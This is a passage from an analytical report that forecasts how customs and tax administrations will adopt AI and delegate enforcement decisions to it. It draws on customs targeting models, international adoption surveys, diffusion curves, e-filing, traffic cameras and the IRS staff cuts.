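Article 7.4 also allows members to pick some consignments at random. Random selection matters more once a service uses a trained model, because the model learns only from past searches. If it gives ceramic tiles a low score, officers stop opening containers of tiles, and no new tile frauds enter the records. The retrained model then scores tiles even lower, and smugglers who notice the lack of searches will start using tile shipments.

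At the port above, with the threshold at 60, 9,000 declarations a week go through without a search, and managers believe 40 of them are fraudulent. If officers also open a random 1% of those 9,000, or 90 a week, they will make 4,680 extra searches a year and should find about 21 frauds. If they find 60 instead, the model is missing roughly three times as many frauds as the managers believed, and the port's other records would not have shown this.

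Random searches look wasteful because officers open 225 containers for each fraud they find, against about six when they follow the model. A manager judged by the hit rate therefore has a strong reason to drop them. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in simulations using several years of customs records from three countries. A strategy that searched a mix of the most suspicious goods and goods the model was unsure about eventually did better than one that always searched the most suspicious goods, because trade patterns changed and the model needed fresh examples. The extra searches went to uncertain cases, so the result supports exploring in general more than it supports random searches.

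### A test on Nigerian declarations

One of the best-known tests of a trained model in customs used Nigerian data. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) built the model, DATE, working with Nigeria's customs service and the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services. DATE first grows decision trees, which split declarations by criteria such as whether the price per kilo is below some figure. Each path through a tree is one combination of warning signs. A neural network then learns which combinations matter for a given importer and type of goods, and predicts whether each declaration is fraudulent and how much extra duty a search would bring in.

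Researchers tested DATE, a model that ranks customs declarations, on part of a five-year set of import records. In that part, 2.24% of declarations were fraudulent. Among the 1% that DATE ranked highest, 92.7% were fraudulent, and searching them would have recovered 49.3% of the revenue at stake.

In a batch of 100,000 declarations, those percentages mean 2,240 frauds. Officers who searched the 1,000 declarations that DATE ranked highest would find 927 of the frauds, about 41 times as many as the roughly 22 they would find by searching 1,000 at random. They would still miss 1,313, more than half, but even a perfect ranking could not catch more than 1,000 frauds in 1,000 searches.

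These figures are impressive, but they come from a replay of old files. No officer acted on DATE's ranking, and no importer had a chance to adapt to it. The test could count only recorded frauds, so any fraud that officers missed or took bribes to overlook was treated as an honest declaration. Random selection is also a weak baseline, since no service picks all its searches that way. A field trial would randomly assign some declarations to the model and the rest to the existing rules, then compare the duty recovered per search. The Nigerian result shows that the patterns exist in the data, but a service that handed selection to such a model would probably gain less than 41-fold.

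### China's image review

China's customs service told the WTO committee that software it already uses to review cargo images can recognise more than 2,000 types of goods in three to four seconds, cutting inspection time by 90% compared with manual checks. Other equipment, including near-infrared scanners and sampling robots, has shortened average clearance by more than 15 hours. Some railway ports now scan every carriage.

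The threshold example shows why scanning every carriage makes sense. If automated review cut the cost of a search from €150 to €15, the cheapest of the three thresholds would fall from 60 to 40 for frauds worth €5,000 each, and officers would check three times as many containers. Cheaper checks can therefore increase the number of checks even when targeting improves. Once software reads every image, nobody has to choose which ones to look at, and the discretion moves to deciding which images justify opening a carriage. China's account gives no threshold for that decision. It also omits the software's rates of missed contraband and false alarms, the two figures an outsider would most want.

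The service did publish one accuracy figure for a different tool, an AI that picks the right product code for 92% of goods at 60 to 100 times the previous speed. Product codes determine the rate of duty, so an error can mean a wrong bill. The report of the session contains a garbled figure for daily volume, "30,000 to 15,000 items", but even at the lower number, an 8% error rate means 1,200 wrong codes a day. The tool is level 2 or level 4 depending on whether an official checks the codes before they take effect, which the report doesn't specify.

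In China, people still judge the firms, which fall into three classes. Advanced certified enterprises get the easiest treatment, "discredited" ones get strict controls, and all others get ordinary checks. Only customs staff who have passed a written examination and a practical assessment may vet a company for the top class. A company's class affects how closely officers check its goods, so an official's decision about the firm comes before any use of the image software.

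### Twelve services, or half of them

Few services appear to have gone this far. WCO (2024) surveyed its 186 members about new technology, and 116 replied. Of these, 12 (10%) had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing or trialling it, 45 were considering it, and 16 reported none of these. If the 70 members that did not reply were further behind, the true share with full deployment would be closer to 6%.

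Two years earlier, a chapter on the same subject, the WTO's *Big data, data analytics, artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022), had reported that around half of customs services used "some combination" of big data analytics, AI and machine learning, and that the other half planned to. The WCO's 2024 figure is lower largely because the question was different, not because services had abandoned AI. Under the WTO's definition, a service that ran statistical reports on a large database would count even if it used no AI. The WCO counted big data separately and distinguished full deployment from trials.

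The WCO's own data give the higher figure if services that were still developing a technology count as users. Of 116 services, 12 (10%) had deployed AI and 43 were developing it, for a total of 55, or 47%. For big data, 23 had deployed it and 41 were developing it, for a total of 64, or 55%. A customs official whose service was running a trial could honestly have answered "yes, we use it" in 2022.

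The count of 12 full deployments is the better number for forecasting delegation, because a trial rarely decides who gets searched across a whole country. It is an upper limit on AI targeting, since the WCO did not ask what the AI was for and some of the 12 may use it to answer importers' questions. In 2023, 69% of tax administrations reported using AI, but that survey covered fewer and mostly richer countries and did not require full deployment, so it does not prove that customs lags far behind. The 43 in development matter for the next few years, but the WCO survey does not show how many trials end in deployment. Respondents named technical skills most often as a training need, so some trials may last a long time.

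### The treaty as a clock

Ordinary risk management, which uses weighted rules, gives a rough guide to how long the remaining customs services might take, because the Trade Facilitation Agreement set dates for it. The treaty came into force in February 2017. Developing countries sorted its measures into three categories: those they would carry out at once (A), those that needed more time (B), and those that needed more time and outside help (C). They chose their own deadlines for B and C, so a late date is one that the government itself once thought realistic.

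By their own account, governments have implemented most of their commitments under the Trade Facilitation Agreement. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) reports that the implementation rate rose from 83.6% at the start of 2025 to 87.3% at the end. By June 2026 it had reached 89%, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). However, about a third of all category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030, and one country has commitments that run until December 2040, according to its profile in the WTO database.

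Governments that can't meet a deadline may ask for a later one. They made 28 such requests in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Developing countries must ask at least 120 days before the deadline, and the least developed countries at least 90 days.

The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Definitive Implementation Dates* (2025) lists 15 members with deadlines in 2026 or 2027 for implementing risk management. Thirteen of them put the measure in category C, meaning they expected to need help with it.

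| Date for risk management | Members |
|---|---|
| February to July 2026 | Mauritius, Angola, Bangladesh, Kenya, Uganda, Ecuador |
| 31 December 2026 | Burkina Faso, Mali, Timor-Leste |
| 2027 | Congo, Egypt, Gabon, Niger, Samoa, Trinidad and Tobago |

Nearly ten years after the treaty took effect, a sizeable group of countries had still not committed to having finished a tool that doesn't require AI. The six dates in the first row have already passed. UNCTAD explains that the WTO database records a measure as implemented once its date passes, even if the country has formally told the WTO that it is not.

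### What UNCTAD found in 26 countries

In early 2026, UNCTAD compared the notified rates in the WTO database for 26 developing and least developed countries with separate assessments made using its own reform-tracking software. The two differed in 89% of cases. The country had done less than the database showed in 77% of cases and more in 12%.

A "case" is probably a whole country. On that reading, 20 countries had a lower overall rate than the database gave them, three had a higher one and three matched. Twenty of 26 is 77% and three of 26 is 12%, and the reported 89% is the sum of those two rounded figures, although 23 of 26 is strictly 88%. UNCTAD's slides for the WTO committee, also titled *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees*, instead say that the level differed for 89% of members' commitments. If UNCTAD had counted several hundred separate commitments, the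 match with whole countries would be something of a coincidence.

A different overall rate in 23 countries would be less alarming than governments misreporting nine out of ten commitments. Some of the rates may have been off by only a point or two, and UNCTAD does not report the size of the gaps. The 26 countries are also not a random sample, since they use UNCTAD's tracking software and many get its help, and UNCTAD has some interest in showing that governments need better monitoring. Still, the direction of the error is hard to dismiss, since 20 countries overstated their rates and only three understated them.

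Much of the overstatement may have arisen without anyone lying. Governments submitted most of their dates by August 2019, then the pandemic disrupted their plans, and many did not update the WTO. The database still counted measures as implemented once their dates passed. Some of the three understated countries may have modernised faster than planned, as the pandemic also pushed customs services towards electronic procedures.

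When governments report their own adoption and nobody checks, actual adoption is probably lower than reported. The WCO's count of 12 full deployments also comes from unchecked self-reports.

### Ten years of the UN survey

A United Nations survey involves more checking. Experts in each country fill in a questionnaire, UN staff compare the answers with other evidence, and the government then reviews the result. The question about risk management is narrow enough to be useful because it concerns using risk management to decide whether officers will physically inspect a shipment.

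In the first global round, UNESCAP (2015), the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, reported a score of 70.0% for risk management across 119 countries. The United Nations' *Digital and Sustainable Trade Facilitation* (2025) reports that 95% of 174 countries have at least a pilot. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2015 figure is a weighted score in which a country gets three points for full implementation, two for partial and one for a pilot. A country with a trial at one airport counts in full towards the 95%, but would add only a third as much to the 2015 score as a country with full implementation.

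A fairer comparison uses the group of eight border formalities that includes risk management, scored in the same way for the same 144 countries. Their score rose from 71% in 2021 to 76% in 2023 and 80% in 2025, a little over two points a year. But the score also covers measures unrelated to searches, such as publishing how long goods take to clear.

The 95% figure also appears to conflict with the treaty list, though both can be correct. The 95% figure leaves eight or nine countries without even a pilot, but 15 countries, all of them in the UN survey, had told the WTO that risk management was still to come. At least six of those 15 must therefore have begun according to the survey but not finished according to the treaty list. The UN counts a measure as partly implemented if it works at some border posts and not at others, so "has risk management" can mean anything from one port to a whole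 country, and "uses AI" will be no more precise.

Countries have adopted single windows more slowly. A single window is one website where a trader submits the documents that every agency needs, so that the health ministry and the customs service work from the same file. Nearly 60% of countries had at least begun one in 2015, though very few had a fully working system. By 2025, 80% had begun one, but only 31% had finished.

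The gap seems to be due mainly to the number of agencies involved. Turkey's single window, which has served customs since 2014, brings together 188 kinds of document from 24 bodies. US officials told the WTO committee in December 2025 that few systems were complete and successful, and that most of the rest lacked cooperation between agencies. A customs service can set up selectivity largely on its own, because it already holds the declarations and employs the officers who search.

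A trained targeting model is closer to selectivity than to a single window. It needs electronic declarations, which 96% of countries had at least begun to accept by 2025, and a record of past search results, which the customs service creates itself. If reforms slow down when more agencies are involved, AI targeting should spread faster than single windows did. Countries still installing weighted rules in 2027 will probably adopt AI targeting last, unless they skip that step and buy a model instead.

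## How earlier government technology spread

Customs services adopted risk targeting faster than single windows, but the order in which tools spread isn't enough to predict dates. To estimate dates, forecasters usually fit a curve to the share of a group that has adopted a technology. The curve tends to be S-shaped, as a few members adopt early, many follow quickly, and the last take much longer. Two formulas for this curve are in common use, and they can give quite different forecasts from the same tax figures.

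### Two formulas for an S

The *logistic curve* has the formula

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the share of the group that has adopted by year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption stops. The growth rate r sets how steep the S-curve is, and m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718.

The formula follows from one assumption, that the number of new adopters in a year equals r × A × (1 − A/K). New adoption depends on how many offices already use the tool (A) and how much room is left below the ceiling (K). This is a model of pure imitation, in which an office takes up a tool because it has seen another office use it, so adoption never starts if no office uses the tool. With 100 tax offices, a ceiling of 100 and an r of 0.4, fewer than one more office adopts over the next year when two use the tool, ten more adopt when 50 use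 it, and about four more adopt when 90 use it.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, removed that last oddity in 1969 with a model of how households buy new durable goods. In the *Bass model*, the number of new adopters in a year equals (p + q × A/K) × (K − A). K − A is the number of offices that have yet to adopt. Each has a yearly chance p of adopting for reasons outside the group, such as a new law or a vendor's offer. The added chance from imitation is q × A/K, which grows as others adopt. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, two of the 100 offices adopt in the first year without any example to follow. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

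Both kinds of reason apply to tax administrations. The OECD publishes its comparisons partly so that tax officials can learn from one another, which encourages imitation. A new generation of language models also becomes available to every administration at about the same time.

Both formulas assume that the maximum level of adoption is fixed from the start and that an office never gives up a tool it has adopted. The second assumption can fail badly, as it did with traffic cameras.

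### Fitting the tax AI figures

In the ISORA surveys, 8.6% of tax administrations used AI in 2016, 29.8% in 2018 and 69.0% in 2023. The logistic curve is easiest to fit with odds, meaning the share that has adopted divided by the share that still could. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds were 8.6/91.4, or 0.09, in 2016, 0.42 in 2018 and 2.23 in 2023. On average, they more than doubled each year between 2016 and 2018 (r = 0.75), then grew about 39% a year until 2023 (r = 0.33).

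At the later rate, 90% of administrations would use AI by about 2027, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 13 years. A forecaster in 2018 had only the early rate and would have expected 95% by 2023, which was 26 points too high. The early rate depends on just five administrations that reported using AI in 2016. If seven had reported using it, r would have been 0.56, and if three had, r would have been 1.03.

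The choice of points and ceiling changes the answer a great deal.

| Curve | Ceiling | Years fitted | Growth | 90% of administrations use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 100% | 2016, 2018 | r = 0.75 | 2022 |
| Logistic | 100% | 2016, 2023 | r = 0.45 | 2026 |
| Logistic | 100% | 2018, 2023 | r = 0.33 | 2027 |
| Logistic | 93% | 2018, 2023 | r = 0.36 | 2029 |
| Logistic | 70.5% | all three | r = 0.83 | never |
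| Bass | 100% | all three | p = 0.11, q = 0.10 | 2029 |

The top row has already proved wrong. The curve through 2016 and 2023 gives 19% for 2018, eleven points too low. The 2027 curve is also wrong for 2016, where it gives 18%, twice the true share.

Only two of the curves, the logistic and the Bass, pass through all three points. On the logistic curve, AI had almost stopped spreading by 2023, whereas the Bass curve has 82% of administrations using it in 2026. The survey answers fit the Bass curve better, because another 24.1% of administrations said in 2023 that they were implementing AI, and almost none of them could go on to use it under the logistic curve's ceiling of 70.5%. The Bass curve also starts from zero in early 2015, which is consistent with the OECD's recollection that AI was not a significant factor in tax administration around that year.

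Three data points are too few to estimate three parameters with any confidence, though, and the two available checks are rough. Transworld Compliance's *Key findings of the Tax Administration 2023*, a vendor's summary of an earlier OECD edition with data up to 2021, reports that more than half of administrations used AI. The Bass curve gives 56% for 2021 and the 2027 logistic curve gives 53%. For 2024, they give 74% and 76%, compared with about 72% in the ITTI answers. Both curves are roughly consistent with both checks, so the checks provide little basis for choosing between them.

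If the Bass fit is right, about seven in ten eventual adopters take up AI because of outside influence and three in ten through imitation. Relabelling older statistical models as machine learning would also show up as outside influence, so this split may not reflect how tax offices adopt AI.

Adoption can also be more uneven than either formula allows. The OECD slides *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026) chart the share of administrations that use AI or are implementing it, which was 45.6% in 2018 and 93.1% in 2023. If the share rose every year, the values in between were 68.3%, 75.8%, 81% and 87.9%, so it jumped by almost 23 points in 2019 and then rose by five to eight points a year. A new survey question or a different set of respondents could cause such a jump. Leaving out 2018 would then make the estimated growth slower and the estimated date of reaching 90% later.

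It therefore seems reasonable to expect that 90% of these 58 administrations will be using AI for some purpose by a date between 2027 and 2029. That share doesn't measure how much enforcement discretion they will have given it by then, and two such quantities can differ greatly, as they did with the electronic tax return.

### Filing by computer

Electronic filing has the longest data series. The OECD compares the share of tax returns filed electronically in 2014 and 2023 for the countries with data in both years. The two right-hand columns show results from the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

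| Tax | 2014 | 2023 | Growth rate r | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 65.6% | 88.9% | 0.16 | 28 |
| Corporate income tax | 77.2% | 95.7% | 0.21 | 21 |
| VAT | 81.0% | 99.4% | 0.41 | 11 |

These numbers are rough, particularly for VAT, where an end point of 99.0% would stretch the 11 years to almost 13. Still, a tax office can apparently introduce the same technology two and a half times as fast for one tax as for another. Legal requirements probably explain the difference. Many countries require most taxpayers to file electronically, and it is easier to require this of a company with an accountant than of a pensioner. Switzerland required electronic VAT returns from January 2024, gave companies that used paper the rest of that year to switch, and ended paper filing in January 2025.

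A legislature can force a million firms to file online, but only a tax authority's own government can force it to let a model refuse refunds. Online VAT filing therefore probably spread faster than tax authorities will delegate refund refusals to models.

By 2024, every administration in the ITTI data that collects personal income tax allowed people to file online. Yet in 2023 about one in ten personal returns was still filed on paper, and paper returns across the main taxes numbered more than 75 million. Growth in electronic filing had also slowed, with its share of personal returns rising by 5.3 percentage points in the two years to 2020 and by 2.7 points in the next three. The comparable measure for AI in enforcement would be the share of decisions a system makes, which no international survey collects.

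E-filing spread because it saved administrations money on processing. It did not also need to improve compliance, and the OECD finds that on-time filing has stayed broadly flat since 2014.

E-filing moves typing from clerks to citizens and takes no decision away from officials. But it puts a government program between the citizen and the tax office, and that program can then reject what the citizen enters. Denmark's system blocks taxpayers' changes to their annual assessments if the changes are inconsistent, conflict with other data or seem highly improbable. This happens more than a million times a year, to over 500,000 people, who must then amend the entry or contact the tax authority. The rejected entries and those people's latest assessments differ by nearly DKK 1.1 billion in total, or up to about €300 per person.

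Blocking an entry is a level 4 decision. Somebody at headquarters decided in advance what counts as improbable, much as customs officials did when they assigned points for suspicious shoes. The OECD notes that few people whose entries are blocked get in touch afterwards, and infers that the burden is small. It might equally mean that some of them gave up a deduction they were entitled to.

### Ceilings below 100%

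Some tax authorities *pre-fill* returns with what they already know from employers and banks, and the taxpayer checks the result. Of 57 tax administrations, 45 (78.9%) pre-filled personal income tax returns in 2018 and 50 (87.7%) did in 2021. The share then stayed at 87.7% through 2023. A straight-line forecast based on the 2018 to 2021 trend would have reached 100% in about 2025.

According to the OECD, how much an administration can pre-fill depends on laws that require banks, employers and others to send it data on time. The types of information pre-filled show this better than the share of administrations that pre-fill at all. Of the administrations that pre-fill, 88% enter wages, 58% interest and 40% capital gains, but only 26% enter childcare costs. Pre-filling is newer for business taxes. According to RegFollower, close to 40% of administrations can pre-fill VAT returns and about a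 quarter can pre-fill corporate tax returns.

Some countries now complete the taxpayer's whole return and treat silence as agreement after a set period. This resembles level 3, except that the decision takes effect when the taxpayer, rather than an official, does not object.

Robotic process automation seems to have hit a lower ceiling. Its use rose from 22.8% of administrations in 2018 to 60.3% in 2023, when the OECD found only 3.5% still implementing it. Transworld Compliance's summary puts the share at half in 2021, so growth slowed from about nine percentage points a year to about five. The logistic curve through all three points levels off at about 66%. That is close to the 63.8% of administrations that would use it if all those implementing it in 2023 finished and no others started.

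A third of tax offices have declined to use keystroke robots, which are inexpensive, possibly because they don't need them. The robots move data between old computer systems, and 98.3% of administrations now have application programming interfaces, which let systems exchange data directly. A low ceiling on adoption may therefore mean that another method has met the same need. AI that selects audits could also see limited adoption in countries where employers, banks and electronic invoices already provide nearly all tax information, because matching those records would leave little for the AI to predict.

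### Online services around the world

All of these series cover a few dozen mostly richer countries, but the UN E-Government Survey scores 194 countries every two years on online services, telecommunications and human capital. Its global average rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The number of countries in the top two of its four groups rose from 138 to 151, and ten countries remain in the lowest. Seven of the 35 countries that changed group moved down.

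The United Nations' *Global Trends in E-Government* (2024) explains that the scores compare countries with one another at one moment, so a country can add services without its score rising. A score of 0.6675 therefore does not mean "two-thirds digital". The scoring criteria also change. EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026) reports that South Korea came first in 2026 although its rank for online services fell from first to fourth, and that year's infrastructure score also covered digital identity checks and data exchange.

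In the 2024 edition, the online services score averaged 0.5754. Among its components, countries scored highest on the institutional framework (0.81), meaning the arrangements that support digital government, and much lower on providing services (0.56) and involving citizens online (0.49). If AI follows the same pattern, national AI strategies and oversight offices will become common well before the systems they are meant to govern, and forecasters who count strategies will overestimate delegation.

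Income strongly influences how far digital government develops, but does not fully determine it. In 2024 no low-income country reached the global average on the overall index. Yet Rwanda, a low-income country with middling telecommunications, scored 0.82 for online services, above the European average of 0.78. A determined central government can evidently buy or build better services than its country's general level of development would suggest, so the customs services still installing weighted rules won't necessarily all be the last to adopt AI.

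Growth in online public services is not yet visibly flattening, even in rich regions. In the European Union, online provision grew about as fast in the latest annual benchmark as in earlier years, according to Capgemini (2026), which produces the benchmark. The EU wants all key public services online by 2030.

### The camera that issues a fine

None of these technologies punishes anyone. Traffic cameras do, which makes them the closest precedent for coercive decisions without an official.

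Automatic traffic cameras go back to the 1960s, when the Dutch firm Gatso introduced red light cameras. Paradise Valley, Arizona, put up speed cameras in 1987, and New York City started using red light cameras in the early 1990s. France began only in late 2003, after President Jacques Chirac had made reducing road deaths a national priority, but it set up a single national programme, with one centre in Rennes to process the offences. Within about a decade it had thousands of cameras.

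In the United States, each state sets its own rules on red light cameras and each city decides whether to use them, often working with a private supplier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counted about 540 communities with the cameras at the peak in 2012. By the early 2020s the number had fallen below 400.

Both voters and legislatures have removed traffic cameras. Houston residents voted out the city's cameras in 2010. Arizona ended its speed camera programme on state highways the same year, and the Texas legislature banned red light cameras in 2019. *These 15 States Don't Have Red Light Cameras, Here's Why* (Frank, 2026) lists Texas, Maine and Idaho among the states that ban or restrict them, and cites constitutional objections, danger to drivers and corruption as reasons. In Chicago, a city official went to prison for taking bribes from the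 company that supplied the cameras.

While the United States has been dropping one kind of camera, speed cameras are spreading to new states. Rose (2026) reports in *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* that millions of American drivers are encountering them for the first time or soon will, including in school zones across Florida. Supporters cite evidence that the cameras make roads safer, but many drivers resent them.

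French opponents of speed cameras had no state legislature to appeal to, and some damaged the cameras with spray paint and fire. In January 2019, during the yellow vest protests, the interior minister said that about 60% of the country's speed cameras were out of action. The government repaired or replaced them. National control seems to have protected the programme from being reversed town by town, as happened in America, although two countries are too few to establish that.

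Logistic and Bass curves never decline, so they cannot reproduce the American red light camera series, which falls. A forecast of how coercive technology spreads needs both a growth rate and a hazard rate, the chance that a state halts a system in any given year.

### Why cameras needed no judge

Issuing a speeding fine, as in the Dutch case, is rule automation because each step is a measurement or a look-up, from the radar reading to the table that sets the fine.

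Traffic camera enforcement still needed judgement about who had been driving. Legislatures mostly dealt with this by changing the law. In France the registered owner must pay unless they can show that somebody else was driving. Many American states turned the ticket into a civil penalty on the owner, with no licence points. Where lawmakers had not settled the question properly, the system was open to legal challenge. In 2015 Missouri's supreme court struck down St. Louis's red light ordinance because it presumed that the owner was driving and left the owner to prove otherwise.

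Cameras therefore spread partly because the law changed to suit them. A forecaster who asks only whether AI can handle today's rules misses the possibility that the rules will change to suit the technology. In the phone exporter's case, a legislature could drop the question of whether the company should have known about the fraud, and refuse the refund whenever any seller in the chain has vanished. A simple database could then decide at level 4. Honest exporters with a vanished seller in their chain would lose their refunds, and the legislature would have abolished the discretion rather than passed it to a model.

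Officials kept some discretion, as they still decide where cameras stand and how far over the limit a driver may go before being fined. In many American programmes a police officer must look at the photographs before a ticket goes out, which puts those programmes at level 2 even though the offence requires almost no judgement.

New South Wales, in Australia, has extended camera enforcement beyond speeding. Since late 2019 its cameras have photographed drivers from above, and software picks out those who seem to be holding a phone. Staff check the flagged images before a fine goes out, so a person still makes the small judgement of whether a dark shape in a hand is a phone.

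### How far the comparison goes

A model that refuses a VAT refund differs from all these cases, and each is useful for only part of the forecast.

| Precedent | What moved | What a forecaster can take from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-filing | Typing, from clerks to citizens | Compulsion can more than double the speed, and use lags behind availability | Whether officials will give up decisions |
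| Pre-filled returns | Data entry, from citizens to the state | Missing data and laws can stop growth below 100% | How an authority treats disputed facts |
| Process automation | Routine keystrokes, from clerks to software | A cheap tool can stall at about two-thirds | Whether AI has a similar rival |
| UN online services scores | Contact with the state, to websites | Frameworks come before services, and a poor state can leap ahead | Any share of decisions |
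| Traffic cameras | Issuing a fine under a fixed rule | States accept machine-issued penalties, and voters can reverse them | How people respond when a model judges them |

The comparison with speed cameras is weakest on checking for errors. A driver who doubts a reading can ask for the radar's calibration record, but no instrument measures whether an exporter should have known that a seller three transactions back was a fraud. The exporter therefore cannot demand an equivalent check, and the authority cannot easily show that the model is better than an auditor. That should make states slower to delegate these judgements than speeding fines. However, refused refunds affect only a few thousand firms, while a speed camera annoys every motorist who passes it, so the kind of political resistance that got cameras removed in Texas may never form.

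A logistic curve needs a starting share above zero, but no public example from a tax administration involves a model that refuses claims on judgement without prior review. The precedents therefore can't date when adoption will begin, though they can suggest how long it takes once it starts, from about eight years for process automation to 28 for personal e-filing.

The record so far can at least put an upper limit on p, the Bass model's yearly chance that an office adopts without an example to follow. If none of the 58 administrations did so in the past five years, that makes 290 chances with no adoption. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of chances) then puts p below about 1% a year with 95% confidence. At 1%, the first of the 58 would adopt within about two years on average. But software able to read a whole case file has not existed for all five years. Counting only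 the past two years raises the limit to 2.6%, or one or two administrations a year. Both limits are too low if an authority has already adopted quietly.

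## How staff, data and money speed delegation up

The Bass model combines every outside reason for adopting a tool into one number, p. For tax offices and customs services, those reasons include staff shortages, new data and the prospect of extra revenue. Legal permission also matters, but an authority that has it still needs a motive to delegate and people who can build the system.

Most of the evidence on these pressures comes from correlations across countries. Rich countries tend to have cleaner data, more programmers and more AI, so a link between any two of them doesn't show which caused which. An Italian study of audit selection has a stronger design, and the American staff cuts of 2025 were sudden enough to serve as a rough test. Neither provides a measure of how far officials had handed over the final decision.

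### Fewer officials, more taxpayers

Suppose 50 auditors handle 5,000 flagged refund claims a year, spending about two working days on each. If the office loses half its auditors, it can halve the time per claim, pay more claims unchecked or let software do part of the work. Software that drafts refusals for an auditor to sign (level 2) would shorten the queue, and each further loss of staff would strengthen the case for level 3.

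The OECD reports that 60% of tax administrations had fewer employees in 2023 than in 2014, and that the labour force per tax employee grew by about 15% on average. In a commentary on these figures, the OECD credits digital tools and AI with maintaining service levels.

The yearly figures suggest that AI deserves little credit for the increase in residents per tax employee. According to the OECD's *Budget and workforce* (2025), a chapter of *Tax Administration 2025*, there were 2,282 residents per tax employee in 2014, 2,592 in 2019 and 2,591 in 2023. The whole increase came by 2019, and in 2018 fewer than a third of administrations had used AI. The ratio then stayed level while the adoption rate more than doubled.

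The timing also counts against the idea that staff shortages drove adoption, since 58% of administrations gained staff between 2022 and 2023. Shortages could have had a delayed effect, because a commissioner who loses auditors in 2017 may not have a working system until 2022. But budgets show no general shift in spending from staff to software. Salaries rose from 71.4% of operating spending in 2014 to 73.0% in 2023, and computing costs rose from 12.3% to 13.5% in a smaller group of countries.

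Retirement may matter more than headcount, because tax administrations can replace the people who leave but not their experience. On average, 28% of tax staff are 55 or older. If they all left evenly over ten years, administrations would lose less than 3% of staff a year. In 2023, 7.6% of staff left for any reason, and administrations hired slightly more people than they lost. But the share of staff with less than five years' service rose from 14.4% to 21.8% in nine years.

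Retirements could speed up delegation even where every post is filled, because an auditor in their second year has more reason to follow a risk score than one who has seen 30 years of refund claims. Retirements also remove the people best able to notice a bad score. No survey shows how often either happens.

### What the IRS cuts did

The United States provides a sharper test because IRS staffing rose and then fell within two years. TIGTA, the IRS's inspector general, reports a 25% fall in the agency's workforce in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026) reports a fall of nearly a third. The IRS has since hired again, but many of the employees who left quickly were experienced, according to *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026).

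In October 2026 the agency's chief called for an "AI-first IRS". *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) describes the aim as getting more from a headcount that was mostly unchanged despite more than 4,000 hires. The call came after staff cuts, which fits the staffing argument.

It is unclear whether technology had filled the gap. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives figures from a later TIGTA report.

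| Fiscal year | Audit and collection staff at year end | Revenue from audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | $7.1 billion |
| 2024 | 27,217 | $10.0 billion |
| 2025 | 19,612 | $6.5 billion |

Audit revenue fell by 35% in 2025 as staff fell by 28%. Compared with 2023, though, staff were down by about 2% and audit revenue by about 8%, so the IRS had roughly returned to where it was before its hiring surge. These figures give no sign that better targeting let a smaller workforce find more tax. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the IRS chief, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently. Any gains may appear later, because audits can take years to close and much of the 2025 revenue came from cases opened earlier.

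The IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Taxgirl's breakdown by income implies a smaller drop of 21%, from 387,000 to 307,000. Either way, officials did not examine tens of thousands of taxpayers whom they would previously have examined.

Automated enforcement held up much better. Revenue from the IRS programme that matches returns against employers' and banks' reports was $4.0 billion in 2023 and $3.9 billion in 2025. Automated collection letters, which the agency paused during the pandemic and restarted in February 2024, kept bringing in money from known debts.

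A staff cut can increase the share of enforcement done by software even if the software is given no new decisions to make. Suppose software sends 40,000 mismatch letters a year and auditors open 60,000 cases. If the auditors' cases fall by half, the software's share rises from 40% to 57%. Nearly all of the software's work here is rule automation, so a forecaster who tracked only the share would mistake the rise for a transfer of judgement.

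The same cuts can make automation look more productive than it is. The IRS unit that runs automated collection brought in 88% more per employee in 2025, with 2,857 staff, down from 4,828. TIGTA warned against reading this as a simple productivity gain, because the restarted letters had raised revenue and the staff count came from the end of the year, after most of the departures.

Treasury officials reported a more favourable figure, a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But collecting unpaid balances accounts for 87% of enforcement revenue, so the total can rise while audits shrink.

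The cuts also removed people who build AI. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff and 80% of its executives in a year. GAO reported that one research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and that officials had neither identified the skills they needed nor planned how to replace them. At the time, 77 of the agency's 126 uses of AI were still in development.

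Much of that inventory dates from better-funded years. In August 2022, when the IRS reported ten uses of AI, Congress gave it about $79.4 billion. Later laws reduced the amount it can spend to about $25.9 billion, according to GAO. The IRS experience suggests that money and staff help an agency build AI, while shortages make its managers want to rely on it. An agency that is short of both for long may want to rely on AI but have few working systems.

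### Records from someone else

Tax administrations are among the most data-rich bodies in the public sector, as the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) notes. The quantity of data helps, but its source matters more, because taxpayers gain from understating their income. If an employer reports paying €41,000 and the worker declares €38,000, software can find the difference by subtraction, without a profile of dishonest workers.

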